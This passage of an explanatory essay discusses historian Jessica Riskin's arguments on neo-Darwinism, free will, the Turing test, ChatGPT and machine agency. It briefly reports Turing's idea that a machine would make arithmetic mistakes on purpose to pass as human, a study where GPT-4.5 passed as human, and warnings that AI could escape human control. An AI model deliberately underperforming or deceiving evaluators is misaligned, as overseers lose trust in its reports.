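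Riskin overstates the link between neo-Darwinism and eugenics, though the link is real. She told Carroll that the founders of neo-Darwinism were eugenicists "pretty much without exception", but one she named, J. B. S. Haldane, attacked compulsory sterilisation in *Heredity and Politics* (1938). Penguin Random House, in its description of *The Power of Life*, blames the denial of agency for "two centuries of eugenic policies", although the word "eugenics" dates only from 1883. Believing in Lamarckian inheritance did not stop people from supporting eugenics. Many eugenicists in France and Latin America relied on it, and hoped to improve the race by fighting alcohol and disease in parents.

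Riskin has drawn criticism for this charge before. After she and Feldman reviewed a book on genetics by the psychologist Kathryn Paige Harden, Nick Patterson wrote a letter to the *New York Review* accusing them of tying Harden to eugenics merely because she had described a genetic score as having a bell-shaped distribution.

None of this history can show that neo-Darwinism is false, because what mice inherit doesn't depend on what Huxley wanted. But it can affect how much weight to give to missing evidence. If biologists avoided a question for decades because it was disreputable, their failure to find anything is weaker evidence that there is nothing to find. That was a fair argument for reopening the question of whether acquired characteristics can be inherited, and biologists have since done so. Epigenetics is now a large field, and Lamarck's case has to rest on its findings.

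### Free will

Riskin made a similar argument about human beings in her February 2025 *New York Review of Books* review of *Determined*, by the Stanford neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky. Sapolsky argues that biology and environment fix everything people do, so nobody has free will. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* defines determinism as the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future.

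Riskin objected that Sapolsky goes through one body of research after another, admits that none of it disproves free will, and then says that all of it together does. She added that science could not settle the matter anyway, because the question is philosophical. She also traced his determinism to theology. In a quiz, she mixed sentences by Sapolsky with sentences by John Calvin, the sixteenth-century theologian of predestination, and asked readers to tell them apart. She argued that determinists think a material brain leaves no room for agency because they still picture matter as a passive artefact.

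Her complaint about the evidence is weak as it stands. Findings that prove nothing separately can make a strong case together, as Coyne objected in Why Evolution Is True's *Another wonky critique of determinism in a review of Sapolsky's book "Determined"* (2025). In his newsletter post *Reader's Digest* (2025), the philosopher Kieran Setiya found a more important gap. He agrees that free will is a philosophical question. The question is whether people could be free even if determinism were true, as many philosophers believe, and Riskin never asks it. She lets Sapolsky assume that if he is right about determinism, he is right about freedom.

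Eclectic Inquiries' *Determinism is not Fatalism* adds that Riskin confuses determinism with fatalism. A fatalist thinks things will turn out the same whatever anyone wants, while a determinist thinks people's wants and deliberations have causes and affect what happens. Sapolsky accepts that people form intentions, learn and change, but he denies that they choose the selves that do these things, and he concludes that nobody deserves blame. He answered Riskin himself in an exchange of letters, *Half-Cups Runneth Over* (2025).

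Riskin could have drawn a better reply to Sapolsky from her historical work. Diderot, whom she counts among the founders of active mechanism, was a determinist, and Lamarck was a determinist about the will. Lamarck wrote in *Zoological Philosophy* that the will is never truly free because it depends on a judgement, which follows from what went into it as necessarily as a quotient does in arithmetic. He still thought that animals acted, formed habits and remade themselves. If he was right about that, people would be agents even if Sapolsky is right about determinism.

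## What does she say about artificial intelligence and machine agency?

If Lamarck's animals were agents even though causes fixed everything they did, then following rules doesn't by itself stop a computer from being an agent. Riskin accepts something close to this, calling it dogmatic to insist that a chatbot can't be intelligent just because it is a computer and not a living thing. She still thinks chatbots are not intelligent, and explained why in her 2023 New York Review of Books essay *A Sort of Buzzing Inside My Head*. The essay contains nearly everything she is known to have said about present-day AI.

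### Turing's imaginary machine and ChatGPT

The essay is about Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", in which he proposed the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. As Riskin describes it, an examiner converses with a person and a machine, both hidden and claiming to be the person. Turing thought we could call the machine intelligent if the examiner couldn't tell which was which. He predicted that by the end of the century an average examiner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

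Turing made up sample conversations with a machine, and on 17 April 2023 Riskin put the same questions to ChatGPT. Turing's machine declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge because it never could write poetry, whereas ChatGPT wrote a bad one. Turing's machine spends thirty seconds on a sum and gets it wrong, while ChatGPT got it right at once. In an easy chess position, Turing's machine finds checkmate, but ChatGPT chose a move that didn't even give check and became incoherent when Riskin pointed this out.

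Turing's machine and ChatGPT differed most over Shakespeare's sonnet. Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, Turing's machine answers that it wouldn't scan. It also rejects "a winter's day", because nobody wants to be compared to one. ChatGPT replied "Certainly!" to both suggestions and produced two more bad poems. Riskin found Turing's machine charming and ChatGPT's answers hollow, like the fake books on a stage set. She and her teaching assistants had also learned that spring to spot AI-written student essays by their flatness, though they can't have known how many they missed.

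Although ChatGPT's chess was bad by any standard, the comparison is less fair than it looks. Riskin admits that an intelligent human being wrote the better answers, but she doesn't mention that Turing's machine was playing the imitation game and ChatGPT was not. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to be a helpful assistant, and Riskin doesn't report telling it to pass for a person. Later in his paper, Turing explains that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect answers would give it away. So the wrong sum, which Riskin counts as part of the machine's personality, may well be deliberate.

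She was also judging a chatbot from early 2023, and she warned that the programs were changing rapidly. By late 2026 the strongest AI systems can work on software for hours without help and have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Turing's own questions are no longer much use for testing them, because his paper appears so often in the text they learn from.

### The argument, premise by premise

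Riskin's main argument doesn't depend on how good ChatGPT was in 2023. It goes roughly like this:

1. Science can judge intelligence only from the outside. Turing wrote in the 1950 paper that the only way to be sure a machine thinks would be to be the machine. When he had to define thinking in a BBC discussion in January 1952, he could only describe it as the buzzing in his head that gave Riskin her title.
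2. A thing looks intelligent only to someone who doesn't know all its rules. Turing thought this was true of people too, who obey laws of behaviour such as squeaking when pinched.
3. Intelligence is therefore only an appearance, with no thinking self behind it.
4. Turing's method for building an intelligent machine aims at that appearance. He would take an unorganised network of simple parts and train it with "pleasure" signals, which fix its current arrangement, and "pain" signals, which disrupt it. The machine would search for answers at random or by a fixed rule, but would never interpret or reflect.
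5. Chatbots descend from this method, so they have the appearance of a person and nothing more.

Turing's views support the first two of these much better than the third. He wrote in the 1950 paper that he did not want to suggest that consciousness held no mystery, but he thought one could answer his question without solving that mystery. Riskin treats a limit on what science can test as a denial that people have minds.

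She has better evidence from other founders of the field. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and early cyberneticist, wrote that "real" intelligence was a myth, like the real magic that a child sees in conjuring tricks. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built Herbert, a robot that moved around an MIT laboratory collecting empty soda cans. Brooks was responding to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued that thinking requires a body engaged with the world. But even Brooks said that intelligence was "in the eye of the observer".

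Turing's friend Max Newman compared thought to the mosaics of Ravenna, which up close are just coloured stones and cement. Riskin takes this as another way of explaining the mind away. But a mosaic is still a picture when viewed from too close, and thought can be made of simple operations and still be thought. Diderot, one of the heroes of Riskin's history, believed this about people.

Riskin's conclusion about chatbots doesn't follow from the founders' beliefs. Engineers can build something without understanding it, and minds evolved without any theory of how they work.

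Riskin thinks the denial of minds also did political harm. She connects it with intelligence testing, eugenics and forced sterilisation, but makes clear that Turing had no such purpose and was himself a victim of the state, which made him undergo hormone treatment for being gay. The connection with testing is strained, because people who rank others by a single score believe intelligence is real and measurable, which is nearly the opposite of calling it a myth.

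### Is behaviour good evidence?

The best reply to Riskin is that nobody can observe another person's thoughts either. Turing pointed out that instead of arguing about whether others think, people usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". They rely on what others say and do. Anyone who accepts this evidence from a person but rejects it from a machine has to explain what the machine lacks.

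One of Riskin's students wondered whether he, like ChatGPT, just found patterns in his experience and repeated them in a slightly different form. "There's no 'I' in ChatGPT," she told him, whereas he was in there thinking. He and the other students asked how anyone could tell. In The New York Review of Books, she answers that people recognise an intelligent being through sympathy and mutual engagement, "a latching of minds", and not by testing it. But people can only engage with what the other party says and does, and Riskin allows that an ability to converse like Turing's imaginary machine might be a "compelling indication" of intelligence. Her position is therefore much closer to Turing's than her conclusion suggests.

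Machines have since done well at the game. The Paris Review reported that in 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled ten of thirty judges at the Royal Society in London, passing the 30 per cent mark that people had taken from Turing's prediction. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which helped to excuse its odd answers. In 2023 Riskin doubted that most people who said the new chatbots had passed were using the authentic test, with five minutes of questions and a hidden human competitor. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran that test in 2025. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time.

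The computer scientist Daniel Jackson writes in *LLMs are not calculators* (2025) that the Turing test is no longer discussed, but that it is as unclear as ever whether sounding human is the same as being human.

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known reason to distrust behaviour as evidence of understanding. He imagined himself in a locked room, following English instructions for answering messages in Chinese. People outside would think someone inside understood Chinese, but he would not. Defenders of machine intelligence reply that the whole system of man and instructions understands Chinese, and that nobody expects a single brain cell to understand it either. Riskin instead finds Searle little help because he treats mental causes as an "optical illusion", which in her view leaves him with the same emptiness as the people he criticises.

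Chatbots learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including what people write about their feelings, so talking like a person is weaker evidence of an inner life in a chatbot than in a creature that has never read anything. But this is no reason to discount a chatbot's success on a problem that nobody had solved before, because there was no answer to copy.

Riskin uses the word "intelligence" both for the ability to work things out and for the presence of someone who does the thinking. Present-day AI systems clearly have the ability, but it is much harder to say whether anyone is there. Literary Hub's *The Imitation of Consciousness* takes the position that language software imitates consciousness without having it, which Riskin could share. On the Conspicuous Cognition podcast, by contrast, one speaker predicts "behaviourism's revenge", arguing that the idea of consciousness as something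 deep and separate from behaviour may be much harder to defend than sceptics think.

### Her other writing and the 2026 interviews

Riskin's historical essays mostly approach AI through its precursors. *Eighteenth-Century Wetware* (2003) compares attempts at artificial life from the 1730s to the 1790s with those of the late twentieth century. *You Are My Friend* (2024) is about early talking machines, including one with bellows for lungs by Wolfgang von Kempelen, who also built the fraudulent chess player. Its introduction mentions audio deepfakes, but its subject is the eighteenth century. *The Restless Clock*, however, continues as far as cybernetics. Steven Shapin, a historian of science, wrote in his review *More than Machines* (2016) that the book's greatest contribution was to ask what people in the past had thought machines were.

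Riskin says very little about AI in the 2026 interviews. In the *Mindscape* conversation, the subject comes up only through the history of computing and her remark that people now use computers as models of life. Carroll uses the term when her dog barks, joking that this is how listeners know she isn't AI. On *Drafting the Past*, she told the host, Kate Carpenter, that she wants to write next about how science and the humanities became separate. In her 2023 essay she blames the founders of AI for part of that split, but she didn't mention them to Carpenter. She discussed computers in connection with her own research. She keeps her notes in Microsoft Word rather than a database program, and her husband once used his phone on a park bench in Oxford to find the weather in Paris on a November day in 1809.

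A fuller episode list for *Entitled Opinions* at Play Podcasts, covering June 2022 to May 2026, doesn't include Riskin, so she almost certainly wasn't a guest on the show in the years when chatbots became famous.

### Passive and active mechanism in an AI agent

As far as is known, Riskin has not applied her two models of a living thing to an AI agent, so the following application and its conclusions are not hers. A suitable example is the kind of social media agent that the literary scholar Ted Underwood describes in *The marionette theater of AI*. It makes plans, decides to remember people and takes notes about them, although it sometimes forgets to. Underwood compares it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to write everything down.

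This agent fits the idea of passive mechanism in many ways. A company chose the objective that shaped its language model, and people wrote the text the model learned from. Someone else set the agent running and pays for the computers. The model usually stays the same while the agent is in use. The agent also doesn't have to deal with hunger or cold, whereas Lamarck's animals change because they need things. Richard Braithwaite, who chaired the BBC discussion in 1952, similarly told Turing that a learning machine would need "springs of action", such as appetites.

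Other features look more like self-making. The agent's behaviour came from training, which adjusted billions of numbers in the model until it performed well, and not from rules written by hand. The agent's notes change what it does later, as if a pegged barrel could move its own pegs. Its posts affect the people who reply to them, and their replies affect the agent. If its owner copies the notes into a newer model, that model inherits what the agent acquired, far more directly than Lamarck's giraffes could.

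Training is harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever succeeded, so the model's own actions help shape what it becomes, much as habits shape an animal. But people usually decide what counts as success, and Riskin denied that Lysenko's wheat was Lamarckian because he had imposed the change from outside. By that standard, training is passive. The same standard, however, would also make schoolchildren passive, since they don't choose what counts as success, and animals, since they don't choose the appetites they are born with.

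Riskin's distinction between active and passive mechanism doesn't clearly classify the agent, because it depends on both where a thing's organisation came from and whether the thing now changes itself. A living thing that has made itself from the start is active on both counts and Paley's watch is passive on both, but the agent gets its organisation from outside and then alters some of its own later behaviour. It is also unclear what "itself" refers to, since the same model can run thousands of agents at once, each with different notes. Even if the agent were clearly active, that wouldn't show that there was an "I" in it, since Riskin's active mechanism also covers algae.

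### AI risk, safety and regulation

Riskin is not known to have taken a position on AI safety or regulation. Her Stanford University profile lists no publications or courses on either subject, though the list is incomplete and omits even the Turing essay.

In that essay she reports other people's warnings that AI could destroy the difference between information and disinformation, cause disasters in power grids or nuclear weapons systems, or escape human control. She mentions the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. She neither endorses nor rejects the warnings, but she calls Elon Musk's talk of "summoning the demon" sensationalist and notes that many of the people giving them were building the technology.

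Riskin compares AI to Charybdis, the whirlpool that nearly destroyed Odysseus. She prefers this to Frankenstein's monster because the monster had a mind and feelings. She denies that AI is intelligent, but her comparison implies that it can still be dangerous, just as a whirlpool can sink a ship without intent.
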